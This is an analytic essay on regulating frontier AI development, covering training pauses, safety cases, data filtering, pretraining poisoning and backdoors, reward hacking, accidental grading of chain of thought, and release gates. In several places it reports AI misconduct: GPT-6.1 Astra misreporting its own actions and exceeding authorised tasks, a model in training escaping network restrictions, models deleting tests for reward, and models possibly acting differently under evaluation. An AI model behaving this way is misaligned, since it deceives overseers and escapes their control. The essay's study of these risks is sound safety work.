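Several senior managers would then review the safety case, and each would have a veto. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his blog post on the guidelines, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists these managers as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that the research managers in charge of a run would also be responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this would count in their performance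 reviews. That gives them a reason to find problems early, but it could also give them a reason to play down an incident.

Even after approval, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert about it within a set time. This matters at night and at weekends, when a fast-moving agent could do a lot before anyone read the alert. OpenAI also wants developers to be able to roll a model back to an earlier version, and to investigate incidents and publish what they find.

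Mowshowitz considers the plan far better than existing practice but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give the board and members of the technical staff a veto, so that the decision does not rest with one layer of management. He would count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it or the model abandons it. This seems right, since a blocked attempt is evidence about the first claim in the Heron example, however well the sandbox worked.

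The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that OpenAI should run RL only if it can guarantee that its agents will not interfere with other people's systems. In his view, OpenAI instead assumes that RL must take place and then tries to minimise incidents. No developer can literally guarantee that its agents will never interfere, so the practical questions are how small the risk must be and who decides.

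### Amodei's proposal for legislation

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposes turning some of these practices into law. Under his five principles, companies would assess risks, undergo tests and audits, admit independent evaluators to work inside them, observe limits on how fast AI systems may help build their successors, and slow progress at the frontier.

The first principle would require companies to assess risk earlier. Anthropic had long supported risk assessments for commercially released models. Amodei now wants companies to do one before each new training run and another before they use the model internally, according to UA.News, and to report serious incidents publicly. For Heron, the first assessment might cover the abilities its developer expects, how its weights will be protected and the conditions for stopping. The second could replace those forecasts with test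 results.

WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes Amodei as calling for "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. His proposal goes further than the MONITOR Act, whose check would come at release, and would apply earlier than the SAFE AI Act's pre-deployment tests.

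A model reaches a capability threshold only after a developer has trained it, so a regulator would have to rely on a forecast to block a run before it starts. Alternatively, it could test the current model and forbid further training until safeguards improve. This second approach is easier to defend in court, but it lets developers create the first dangerous version.

Amodei opposes a general halt, arguing that it would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued for slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. A gate on training fits this aim because it can make the start of each run depend on progress on safety, whereas a ban would stop the work regardless of that progress.

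In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports mandatory assessments with independent audits but worries that companies could game them. He claims that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and keeps another that reflects what it really does. A company required to write a report might therefore write a good one and change little else. It would help if the law specified who audits the assessment and what happens when the auditor finds it inadequate.

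OpenAI said in a related proposal the same day that developers across the industry should show they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, starting with whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). The company suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one of the shared metrics. A week earlier, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements they would need before crossing each threshold.

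### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in the second half of 2026. The table gives their stated reasons.

| When | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI's RL training on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | To secure and test research environments and extend monitoring |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned RL run | Still on hold in mid-August | To check safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment |
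| September | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | A model in training had got past network restrictions |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic's pre-training of its next flagship model | At least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

The August measures followed the Hugging Face breach and early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that, while the largest run was on hold, the company trained and evaluated models at a smaller scale to see how they behaved. A gate should work this way, with the developer using the delay to collect evidence for the decision.

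OpenAI reported that the changes required substantial engineering work and brought significant costs and delays to frontier research. It stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed workloads one by one before letting them resume. Many Astra workloads were still waiting for secure environments when the company described the changes. The new monitoring added an estimated 20 per cent to the inference compute it covered. Staff also had to pause any activity behind a likely violation of a critical security boundary unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

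In September OpenAI stopped training again, for 11 days according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The article also reports that the company now has a control room that can stop a research workload's model outputs within 35 seconds of an order. The control works in the systems that run the models, so research teams do not have to build their own off switches. It can limit the damage from a run that should not have gone ahead, but only if staff notice that something is wrong.

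Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. According to Global News, Amodei described it as a way to hold the company to a higher standard and said he would extend it if progress on safety and security was not good enough by January. UA.News reports that Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety, security and compliance, with more than 100 other employees to follow. The company also moved sensitive training to isolated clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

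Amodei calls six weeks a substantial delay because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says the US lead over Chinese developers is usually no more than 6 to 12 months. Six weeks would use up about a tenth to a quarter of that lead. One such delay looks tolerable, but a delay before every new model would add up unless Chinese developers slowed too or the time spent sped up later work.

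These costs weaken the claim that scrutiny at this stage is cheap. Reading a safety case may take a few people a week, but delaying the run because the case is inadequate can leave a lot of hardware and staff idle. If Heron's 20,000 chips would otherwise earn $2 an hour each, six idle weeks would cost about $40 million. A developer can usually use the chips for other work, so losing time to competitors is probably the larger loss.

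### Reviewing a model that does not exist yet

Developers can forecast how well a model will predict text more reliably than they can forecast whether it will be able to plan a cyberattack or will try to deceive its graders. A reviewer who demands an accurate list of Heron's future abilities will either block every run or accept guesswork.

This is a serious problem for a gate on pre-training. But reviewers can still check whether the company could protect the weights from a capable thief, whether its monitors work, and whether it has agreed which results would make it stop. Anthropic's delay rested on considerations like these, none of which required an exact forecast. The developer could prepare for the most capable model it considers plausible, and relax the protections if the result turns out weaker.

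Reviewing an RL run before it starts is easier than reviewing a pretraining run because a model already exists. Heron's reviewers could test the base model and the versions from earlier RL runs before deciding on the next one. They would still have to judge how much the new run might add to the model's capabilities.

Testing checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved partway through a run, narrows the uncertainty further. The developer can continue only if each checkpoint's results stay within limits it agreed in advance. The spacing of the tests matters a lot. If a rule requires a test each time training compute doubles, the last test before Heron finishes pre-training comes at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is halfway through a five-week run, so the model would train for about 17 more days before another test was required. Weekly tests would cut the gap to 7 days.

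Doubling rules work even less well in post-training. Suppose an RL run adds 10 per cent to Heron's compute. If the rule counts raw compute, the next test would not be due until the total reached 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the developer could finish the RL run without testing Heron, even if the run made it much better at hacking. Tests tied to each run, or to signs of new abilities, would be more likely to catch this.

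Checkpoint tests have limits. A short test can miss an ability that more training would easily bring out, which is why early company policies called for evaluations that draw out a model's full capabilities. A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Thorough tests can take longer than the interval between checkpoints, and a developer that kept training while they ran would have a newer and less familiar model by the time the results came back.

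### Many runs instead of one

The case for scrutinising a training run before it goes ahead is strongest when development has one large, final run. Pre-training still fits this description fairly well, but post-training does not, because a company can start several reinforcement learning runs from the same base model, combine what it learns and begin again.

For example, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model performed poorly on alignment tests, including tests of honesty about its own actions. The company hoped to put the same base model through further RL runs and build later versions of GPT-6 from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. A safety review required before pre-training would have taken place once, before any of the problems appeared.

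OpenAI paused RL, and Anthropic postponed pre-training. A law that covered only one of these stages would have missed one of these cases. If it covered every experiment in both stages, reviewers would face a stream of small runs, and review would become frequent and burdensome.

One answer is to review a training programme instead of a single run. Heron's developer would submit a plan for pre-training and the first series of RL runs, with limits on total compute, access to tools and measured abilities. It would then need a new review only to exceed those limits. The EU guidelines already support part of this approach, since they treat a developer's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle that began with pre-training.

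This would keep the number of reviews manageable, but reviewers would have to follow a changing project for months and be able to detect when a developer had gone outside the agreed limits. A review meant to happen before training would then start to resemble continuous supervision of the company.

### Who can lift the gate

Anthropic chose the length of its delay and will decide when it ends. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November start date or will see the day pre-training begins. Anthropic also kept releasing new models in the weeks before its stock-market listing. An outsider therefore cannot easily tell whether the delay is restraint that sets the company back or an ordinary change of schedule.

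There is some evidence that the delay was real. Anthropic had already told investors in its listing documents of 26 October that it had put off pre-training a new base model for more than a month to protect its weights. Because a false statement there could bring legal liability, Tech Trenches accepts that the company probably did reschedule something. The documents do not commit Anthropic to holding off training until an outsider is satisfied.

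Competition makes it harder for companies to stick to voluntary delays. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, under which a cautious company would not lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic's new rule against using a model to help build its successor lasts only 14 days, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry. Companies seem willing to accept short delays on their own, but longer ones only if others must do the same.

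Independent reviewers can make a self-imposed gate more credible. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements in November with four outside assessors, whose first task is to examine alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. The assessors can test the company's claims, but executives still decide whether a run continues.

A court or regulator could make that decision instead of the company. In September Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards. Mowshowitz reports doubts about whether such an order would be compatible with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A statute could define the evidence required, the deadlines and the right of appeal in advance. This would be fairer to developers than an emergency lawsuit,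 and they would find it harder to abandon under commercial pressure.

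## The case for scrutinising data, reward signals and tools

Someone who reviews a training run before it starts has to judge a model that does not exist yet, but they can usually examine the dataset, the graders and the code directly.

Supporters of scrutiny at this stage argue that these inputs determine a model's knowledge and habits. Heron gets most of its knowledge from the pre-training dataset, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour the graders score highly. It is easier to leave a document about enhancing viruses out of the dataset than to remove that knowledge from a trained model. Some faults may not show up in the finished model unless a tester knows what triggers them.

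### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The most thorough public test of data filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of data. They trained one model on the whole dataset. For others, they removed text on dual-use biology, meaning knowledge that helps both medicine and weapons.

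Their filter first ran a keyword search, which cleared more than 90 per cent of documents, and then used a small language model trained to recognise hazardous text to classify the rest. The filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computation as training. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every document the keyword search had flagged, a little over 8 per cent of the pre-training data.

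When the filtered models had to judge possible answers one at a time, they did no better than chance on the removed topics. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of related biology text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with safeguards added after training, which attackers can usually undo within a few hundred steps.

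The resistance is less impressive in absolute terms. The fine-tuning used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, since the fairly harmless test materials they used had cost more than $200,000 to create. Filtering is especially useful for open-weight models, because a developer cannot monitor or recall the copies people download.

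Filtering also cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. An agent with web search could therefore look up much of what its developer had removed. A post-training method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen topic, made it harder for models to use supplied information. No combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

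Anthropic reported a smaller effect in its own trial. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. The unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the trial cannot show how well the method would work on a frontier model.

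*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering training data had a larger effect on larger models, even though larger models learn more from each example and so might make better use of whatever a filter misses. The study used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, removing individual medical tokens left a model about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about 1/30 of the compute. Both effects grew with model size, but the largest model had less than a hundredth of Heron's parameters.

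Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. Precise scientific facts appear in a small part of the training data, while rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests can come from almost anywhere. O'Brien and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also finds that filtering works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

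### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means planting material in a training dataset to change how the resulting model behaves. The change is often a backdoor, a behaviour that stays hidden until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in the model's input.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the dataset. If that share were 0.1 per cent, poisoning Heron would take 20 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could plant. The team trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger models proportionally more data, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish when it met the trigger.

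The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. If the number of documents needed stays roughly constant at larger scales, poisoning gets easier as datasets grow, because the attacker has more places to plant the same amount of text.

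Gibberish is more of a nuisance than a catastrophe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models of up to 4 billion parameters that could carry out tasks on a computer. They found that a harmful planted behaviour could survive clean post-training and was stronger in larger models. The behaviour was weak when they planted only 2,500 documents, so the figure of 250 may not carry over to more complicated behaviour. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) examined whether planted web text gets through a developer's data collection and cleaning in the first place, and concluded that such attacks are feasible.

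These results are the best evidence that testing a finished model is not enough. The poisoned models in Hu and colleagues' experiments did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger. A tester who did not know the trigger would have to guess it. But poisoned text can also look ordinary, so a filter would have to catch nearly all of it. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend paying attention to where data comes from and checking an agent's actions before they run.

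### Graders that reward the wrong thing

A simple model of learning shows how quickly reward hacking, such as deleting failing tests to earn full marks, can take over. Suppose that Heron has two ways to handle a coding task, an honest repair and the deletion of the tests. Each training update changes the odds of deletion as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(learning rate × score gap)

The score gap is the average score for deletion minus the average score for honest repair. Suppose honest repairs succeed 30 per cent of the time and deletion always gets full marks, so the gap is 0.7. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update raises the odds of deletion by about 7 per cent. If Heron starts by deleting tests in one attempt out of 100, it will do so in half its attempts after about 66 updates, and in 99 out of 100 after about 131. Real training is much messier, but it also makes deletion more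 likely for as long as deletion scores better than honest repair.

The task setting can cause the same problem even when the grader is sound. If an engineer leaves the answer key in a folder Heron can open, the model gets high scores for finding the key. When the grader is itself a model that gives confident answers higher scores, training will reward confidence whether or not the answers are right.

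A reviewer who reads the grading code can see that it never checks whether the tests still exist, and an engineer can fix that in a few lines. After training, the developer sees only a high score. A new test with a better grader might reveal the exploit, but the model may also have picked up a broader habit of looking for shortcuts, which is harder to find and remove.

### OpenAI's accidental grading of reasoning

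In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed a fault of this kind in its own training. Some graders had been able to read the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its intentions.

OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects such grading and applying it to past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, an independent assessment of the disclosure, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among the affected models. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake on a larger scale, exposing the reasoning in 8 per cent of RL episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

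OpenAI then looked for damage and found no easily measured difference between scores from graders that could see the reasoning and scores from graders that could not. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, provides a measure of how far an observer can rely on a model's reasoning to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found that this measure stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. It retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the measure, but did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. In most of its further experiments, OpenAI graded the reasoning in more attempts than the accident had affected, and the features of the reasoning that it tested did not change substantially.

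Redwood Research mostly accepted OpenAI's conclusion that the error probably did little harm. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the disclosure had caused. But the measurements could have missed a rarer effect. If GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned a wish for power in one out of 1,000 affected attempts, and the grader marked it down only in those attempts, that would be about 15 attempts in every million. This is too few to move an average, but training might still have taught the model to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer estimated a chance of about 3 per cent that the model had learned to hide something of this sort.

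OpenAI's experience supports early scrutiny fairly well. A scan of the training set-up showed that the graders had seen the reasoning, but the effect of this remained partly unclear even after months of data about the finished models. The scan came too late for the affected models, but a developer could do the same check before each new training run. The reviewer also warned that later models could inherit a hidden fault by training on earlier models' outputs.

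### Tampered tools and badly designed tools

Developers build frontier models using a large amount of third-party software. Training frameworks such as PyTorch handle the calculations and depend on many smaller packages. Outside firms may also supply RL environments, including their tasks and graders.

RAND warns that poor management of these dependencies can expose a model to attack. In its guide, it recommends isolating the training systems, giving staff only the access their jobs require, and checking code and test data for tampering. It also suggests watching for odd patterns in the training loss, the measure of a model's prediction errors. Such monitoring might catch a crude attack, but 250 poisoned documents in a dataset of many billions of tokens would hardly change the average loss.

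These are security controls, used mainly to check whether someone has interfered with the system. Safety scrutiny is about what the system will produce when it works as designed. Suppose Heron's developer buys 5,000 coding environments from a supplier. A digital signature can show that nobody changed them on the way to the cluster. But if the supplier's grader gives full marks for deleting tests, Heron will learn to delete tests even though the signature is valid.

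Conversely, an attacker might alter a software package to steal Heron's weights without changing how the model behaves, and a review of the graders would find nothing wrong. Developers therefore need both checks, probably done by different people. A security engineer can trace where a package came from, but testing a grader requires someone who understands the task to try to earn a high score without doing the work.

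### What developers have to disclose

Current law deals mostly with data. In the EU, every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the market must publish a summary of the content used to train it, and the European Commission issued a template for this in July 2025. Developers give the size of their data in broad bands, name the main public datasets, list the web domains they took the most content from, and state whether they used licensed data, users' data or synthetic data. Heron's 20 trillion tokens would put it in the top band for text, which covers everything above 10 trillion.

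The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders and others with a legal interest in the data. A reader might learn from it that Heron's dataset included a large scientific archive, but not whether the developer had removed the dangerous virology papers. The template covers how developers remove illegal content, but much hazardous science is legal to publish. It has no section for graders, RL environment design or software dependencies.

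The EU AI Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it, which the Commission's AI Office can ask to see. This documentation is more useful for safety than the public summary, but it still concentrates on data, and the regulator has to know what to ask for. California has required a public overview of training data since January 2026, with similar gaps.

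Outsiders learn little from voluntary disclosure. OpenAI has reported filtering hazardous biological knowledge from the data for an open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that companies' published descriptions of their models often omit how much data they filtered and how much computation the filtering used. Without those figures, outsiders cannot compare companies' filters.

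### Twenty trillion tokens

Frontier datasets are too large for anyone to read in full. One person reading Heron's nonstop at 250 words a minute would need more than 100,000 years to finish.

Software can do most of the reading with little compute. The two-step filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1 per cent of the training compute. The share would be smaller for Heron, because the compute such a filter needs depends on the size of the dataset, not the size of the model. An auditor could then check the filter by reading a sample of what it let through.

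Random sampling is better at finding common faults than rare ones. Suppose Heron's dataset contains 20 billion documents and the auditor checks a random sample of one million. If one document in 100,000 still contains hazardous biology, the sample will include about ten, enough to show that the filter misses some. If an attacker has planted 250 documents, the chance of finding even one is about 1 in 80. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to audit a filter, but it can't reliably rule out poisoning. Developers would do better to address poisoning by limiting which sources they trust and recording where each document came from.

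Graders and environments are a smaller problem. A developer may have thousands of them, but it can test each one by running a model against it and reading the attempts that score suspiciously well.

### Secrets

A company's choice of data and its RL methods are among its most valuable secrets. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that AI companies reveal little about pre-training because of competition and worries about copyright. Publishing a filter's exact rules could also help people get around it.

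A regulator or auditor could examine this material without making it public, and many other industries accept confidential inspections. During the review of its grading error, OpenAI answered most of the reviewer's important questions by adding information to its post. It did not publish how much RL it had done, which is commercially sensitive, although an outsider most needed that figure to judge whether a very weak effect could have added up. An assessor with confidential access could use the figure without publishing it, but someone would still have to check that the data a company declares is the data it used.

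### From one input to later behaviour

Even a reviewer with full access may not know how a particular input will affect a model. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some of its French from occasional French phrases in English documents. A reviewer reading those documents one by one would probably not have predicted this. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that it is also unclear whether a model can gain a dangerous ability by combining information from documents that a filter rightly judged harmless.

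Filters can also behave in ways their designers don't expect. In Anthropic's trial, one classifier was the most accurate on artificial test documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it as a second step in filtering real data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the hazardous test than the model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the real documents differed too much from the artificial ones. If a rule only required a certain accuracy on a standard test, a filter could therefore pass and still not work.

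To measure what a filter did, researchers need to compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out certain viral genomes, and other researchers later improved some of its dual-use abilities by fine-tuning it on those genomes. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. That study trains pairs of small models to make the comparison. For Heron, an unfiltered second model would take another five weeks on the cluster and would have the abilities the filter was meant to prevent.

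Supporters can reply that a reviewer need not trace every document to a behaviour. Some links are direct, as when a grader rewards a model for deleting tests. For broad subjects such as virology, small-scale experiments give a fair idea of what removing the material will do. Where the link is unknown, engineers who later discover strange behaviour can search a record of the inputs for its cause. This is a good argument for keeping records and fixing known faults, but it does not support requiring developers to get approval for each dataset.

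### Ordinary software

Hospitals, weather forecasters and students use PyTorch and similar packages, as do frontier AI companies. If developers had to prove that every tool they made could not contribute to a dangerous model, the requirement would cover much of modern software. Volunteers maintain many of these packages, and some would stop maintaining them.

The frontier developer could bear the duty instead. It would keep an inventory of the datasets, graders, environments and software that go into each large run, with versions and suppliers, and test the ones that directly shape the model's behaviour. A student who uses PyTorch would have no obligations, and the volunteers would have no new paperwork. Frontier developers could use contracts to require commercial suppliers of RL environments to provide the grading code and a list of known faults.

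Even this would slow the developer down. Engineers change graders and training code constantly, sometimes during a run, and a committee that had to approve every change would delay urgent fixes as well as risky changes. Automated checks on each change, like OpenAI's scan for exposed reasoning, would be much less disruptive. But these checks can only look for faults that someone has already thought of, so people would still need to review a new type of grader or environment before its first large run.

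## The case for scrutinising release and use

A reviewer who has read every grader and sampled the dataset still has to guess how the graders and data will shape the model. Once Heron is finished, testers can ask it for help culturing a virus, or give it access to a copy of a bank's network, and observe what it does.

People who want scrutiny at release and use hold two views. Some would test each finished model and keep dangerous ones off the market. Others doubt that anyone can judge a model's safety apart from the people and systems around it, so they would police how people use models and protect whatever an attacker might target.

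### Certifying models like aircraft

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which modern economies need but which can kill many people if badly designed or run. He would model AI regulation on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Models would go through technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any that fell short.

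Amodei did not favour this earlier because nobody knew what form the dangers would take. Rules written in 2023 might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He thinks Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that upended cybersecurity, showed that some dangers are now clear enough to test for.

Requiring approval only before release also avoids restricting research. Heron's developer may train dozens of versions and sell two, and only those two would need approval. Testers can examine a model that is no longer changing, and the company has a strong reason to cooperate because it cannot sell the model until it passes.

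The comparison with aircraft and medicines is weakest on speed. Amodei himself says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, planned a successor for October and released a different one in November. At that pace, a certifier would have weeks to assess each model. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticised many policy proposals for failing to confront the technical and strategic realities of building powerful AI safely.

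### Anthropic's proposal for tests and a power to block

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to very large developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These developers would test for four kinds of risk: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of the model, and automated research that could speed up any of the other three.

The developer runs its own tests first. It publishes the results in a system card, which describes a model's abilities and behaviour, whenever it puts a materially more capable model on general release or materially weakens the safeguards. Every six months it also publishes a risk report on all the models it serves to outsiders and any substantially riskier ones it uses internally.

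An independent evaluator, which must have no financial interest in the developer, then checks this work. It has access to the unredacted reports and the most capable models, and it publishes a review that includes any disagreement with the developer's assessment of each risk. Companies might look for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. A government agency could eventually do the evaluations itself.

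For the decision to block a model, Anthropic offers options rather than one design. In the main one, an agency looks for four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluation.
- The evaluator was not qualified or not independent.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

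The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further covered models until the developer fixes the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, the law might require the agency to go through a court and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. Under the second restriction, an agency that thought an evaluator had been too generous could challenge only the evaluator's independence, qualifications or access.

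This framework is much weaker than aircraft certification because it doesn't require an evaluator to approve each launch beforehand, although Amodei's comparison with aircraft suggests that it should. Suppose Heron goes on sale in March with a system card, and in June the evaluator concludes that Heron gives serious help to people making biological weapons. The agency could stop the developer's next launch and perhaps restrict Heron, but customers would already have had it for three months.

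Anthropic's later draft bill is narrower still, because the dangers that would allow a court to halt a model do not include automated research. Baker Botts reports that the draft would also bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking to suspend a model.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in November, is closer to true certification. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to examine the model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if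 the government missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default.

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The draft would also override state AI laws. The federal approach is voluntary for now. President Trump's executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government early access and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The accord he and six chief executives signed in September relies largely on voluntary steps such as internal and external audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

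### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies already have their own release gates. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why GPT-6 Astra became the first model the company rated Critical for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In expert-led tests, Astra built an attack that let it run commands on a computer after the computer's hardened browser opened a single file.

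OpenAI released the model anyway, with restrictions. At first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Wider access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that looked risky got stricter refusals. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

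Refusals at that rate are not enough by themselves. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 59 per cent of the time, though real attempts are not independent. OpenAI evidently saw the need for more safeguards, because it also runs classifiers for cyber abuse and monitors that stop a task when the model seems to exceed its authority.

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra altogether. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and went beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it would use outside tools when this was unsafe. The model was less prone to "laziness", the tendency to make less effort when a task gets hard, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence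 against the risk of unauthorised actions.

OpenAI cancelled a launch because of test results, which is how a release gate should work. But this was a fairly easy case, because a model that misreports its own work is also a bad product. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. A harder case would be a model that customers loved but that endangered other people.

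The decision also covered only one product, and a release gate does not stop a developer from training new models from the same base. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI kept the base model for further training, this time with rewards for the right behaviour. Seven weeks later, the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

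Supporters of the release gate can answer that every model derived from a rejected one must pass its own tests before customers get it. That protects customers if the new training removes the fault and the tests can detect whether it has. It doesn't restrict how a company uses the rejected model in the meantime, for example to write code or training data.

### Why an email has no safety rating

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that safety depends on who is using a model, for what, and with what defences around it, so testers cannot certify a model as safe.

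Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might mention an urgent deadline on the recipient's project and ask them to click a link. A manager could send the same words. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input when it writes the email. To be sure that Heron never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing any emails.

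The argument is that whether an output does harm depends on its context, which an attacker can hide from the model. So a model left to judge requests on its own will help some attackers and refuse many innocent people, however well its developer trained it. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply this argument to biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs answered are ordinary questions about bioengineering.

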